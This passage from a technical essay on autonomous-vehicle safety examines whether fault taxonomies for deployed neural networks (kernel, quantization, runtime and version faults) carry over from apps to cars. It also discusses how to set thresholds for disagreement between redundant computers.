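Aviation engineers are cautious about giving software any failure probability at all. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that the guidance for conventional aircraft software deliberately avoids such figures and instead requires a more rigorous development process for more critical functions. Pai argues that a trained model can have a meaningful failure probability, because it depends on which inputs the model receives:

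probability of a wrong answer = sum of Pr(x) over every input x that the model gets wrong

Here Pr(x) is the probability of meeting input x in service. A platform-dependent fault adds more inputs to the sum. Suppose a faulty kernel fails only on scenes with more than 200 objects, and one frame in 100,000 shows such a scene. At 30 frames a second, the car would meet one about every 56 minutes on average. If the car never meets such a scene, the same fault adds nothing to the sum. A taxonomy can list the kernel fault, but it does not record how often the car will meet those scenes.

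The taxonomies also omit severity. Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, propose judging it from symptoms, with crashes ranked above display faults. That ranking is reasonable for prioritising repairs but can mislead in a safety case. A car that registers a detector crash can slow down or warn the driver, but nothing triggers either response when the detector keeps running and wrongly reports an empty road. Crashes are the most common symptom in the taxonomies, so testers who divided their time by symptom frequency would spend most of it on faults that are relatively easy to notice.

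Public reports also overrepresent faults that people notice. Most of the data come from consumer software, some of it more than six years old. Rare faults get little attention even when somebody reports them. In their phone study, Chen and colleagues grouped symptoms they saw fewer than three times under "Others". This keeps a taxonomy readable, but a safety engineer may care most about a fault that happened once and that nobody understood.

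### Do the same faults occur in vehicles?

One could accept all these objections and still argue that a taxonomy is useful in a safety case because the fault mechanisms carry over from apps to cars. Carmakers use converters, number formats and kernels similar to those app developers use, so they can make the same mistakes, though perhaps more or less often. Recent studies of driving software largely support this.

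In *Scalpel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested the runtimes in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. They built new models from parts of real driving models, gave them the multiple inputs and outputs that such systems require, and compared their results in the training framework with those in the vehicle's runtime. They found 16 crashes in Apollo, of which developers confirmed 10, and nine in Autoware. The causes of the Apollo crashes included unimplemented functions, incompatible arguments and too little memory, all of which also appear in the studies of phones and browsers.

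The tests also found 21 cases of invalid or inconsistent output in Apollo and 16 in Autoware. Together these make up 60 percent of the problems found in the two systems, about four times the share of wrong output in public reports. The comparison is rough, because the models were artificial and some inconsistencies came from randomness. But it fits the suspicion that people find far more wrong outputs by testing for them than by waiting for complaints.

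*Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) reports a similar problem in a real driving model that looks for unexpected objects in road scenes. When the developers compiled one of its attention kernels with TensorRT and ran it in 16-bit floating point on a Jetson AGX Orin, the output looked almost nothing like PyTorch's, so they had to change how they exported the model.

The frequencies carry over much less well, even between two driving systems. Chen, Huai and colleagues classified 1,331 bug fixes in Apollo and Autoware from before mid-November 2023. These are some of the categories:

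| What the fix changed | Apollo | Autoware |
|---|---|---|
| Path planning | 9.2% | 27.3% |
| How modules work together | 12.4% | 4.6% |
| Building and compiling | 8.5% | 5.4% |
| Configuration and environment | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| Software dependencies | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Interpretation of sensor data | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The study covers whole driving systems, so many of these faults don't involve a neural network. It includes only fixes that changed a single file. That probably excludes some deployment faults, since a developer may have to change the model, the configuration and the code together to fix one.

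These results justify testing a vehicle for the faults that app developers have reported, but they don't justify assuming that the percentages are the same for vehicles or that the list is complete. They come mainly from open-source driving software, and drones or medical devices could have other problems.

### Fixed hardware and qualified tools

A carmaker has much more control over its platform than an app developer. It can choose one chip, freeze every software version and use qualified tools. Some categories of fault then disappear, but others hardly change:

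| Fault | On one fixed platform with qualified tools |
|---|---|
| Differences between phone models or browsers | Disappear |
| Unsupported operation | Appears before release, but the workaround still needs testing |
| Incompatible software versions | Unlikely to appear after testing, but can return with any update |
| Ignored quantization scales | Should disappear if the tool's evidence covers this file format and chip |
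| Silent fallback to the CPU | Disappears if the runtime cannot use the CPU |
| Wrong input preparation | Persists, because the mistake is in the carmaker's own code |
| Delays or lack of memory under load | Persist |

Choosing a single supplier does not guarantee that the software will be compatible. The PixOOD developers found that the version of ONNX Runtime available for their Jetson board needed version 8 of an NVIDIA library, but the board's system software came with version 9. They ran the compiled model directly through TensorRT instead.

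The code that protects the car from a late or missing result can also be faulty, whatever tools the carmaker uses. Chen, Huai and colleagues describe a fix to a check for outdated perception data. Before the fix, when the data were too old, the program deleted a different set of signals and kept the outdated ones. A developer who cites such a check as protection against a slow detector should inject a delay and watch what the car does.

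### Two computers that disagree

Carmakers can protect against a faulty computer by having a second one check it. Two computers of different designs are less likely to share a fault, but more likely to disagree when neither is faulty. Shin's INT8 classifier gave different labels on a Jetson's GPU and CPU for 3.9 percent of photographs. If frames from a car's 30-frame-per-second camera behaved like independent test photographs, two computers that differed this much would disagree 1.17 times a second (30 × 0.039), or about 4,200 times an hour.

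Consecutive frames are very alike, so a computer that gets one wrong will often get the next wrong too. Two computers might agree for several minutes, then disagree for a full second while a distant pedestrian is barely detectable. The average rate could also be quite different from 3.9 percent, because Shin's classifier chose between 1,000 labels, some very similar, and a pedestrian detector has a different task.

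A common way to deal with occasional errors is to wait for several frames. Pai gives the example of an aircraft camera that looks for "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. The system reports a sign if the detector sees it in at least six of 12 images, so it fails if seven or more miss it. If the detector misses 10 percent of images independently, the chance of failure is

Σ C(12, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(12 − i), for i from 7 to 12, or about 0.00005

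That easily meets the target of 0.0002 per taxi. But if all 12 images were so alike that the detector either detected the sign in all of them or missed it in all of them, the chance of failure would be 0.1, 500 times the target. Pai recognises that the images are not independent and uses the calculation only to set the requirement. Engineers must test whether the detector meets it on real sequences of images.

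The same rule could decide when a difference between two computers counts as a fault. Suppose the car raises an alarm if the computers disagree in at least six frames of any block of 12. If disagreements were independent and occurred in 3.9 percent of frames, the car would raise a false alarm about once in 42 hours. If the same number of disagreements came in runs of 30 frames, every run would trigger an alarm, or about 140 an hour. To choose the threshold, carmakers therefore need to record both computers' answers on long drives and measure how long the disagreements last, which they cannot do with tests on separate photographs.

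Comparing the detected boxes with some tolerance also helps. The computers could count as agreeing if both place a pedestrian within half a metre of the same spot, even when their scores differ. But all this tolerance has costs:

- Twelve frames take 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 5.6 metres.
- A faulty computer that misses a pedestrian in five of every 12 frames would never raise the alarm.
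- Two computers cannot settle which of them is right. If the car brakes when either one sees a pedestrian, it will brake more often for nothing, and if it waits for both, it will miss more people.

A third computer could break the tie, at extra cost. Running both detectors in FP32 might remove most disagreements, since Shin's FP32 labels always matched, but this could be too slow. Using the same INT8 kernel on both would also make them agree, but then a fault in that kernel would affect both. Hawkins and colleagues note that a backup without machine learning can reduce how much the carmaker has to prove about the model. A simple radar system might serve as that backup, although it would have its own blind spots.

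Comparing the outputs of two computers, with sensible thresholds for disagreement, should quickly reveal a large fault that affects only one of them, such as ignored quantization scales. The comparison does not protect against a mistake in software they share. If the same code prepares the images for both and swaps red and blue, the two computers may agree while both miss a pedestrian.
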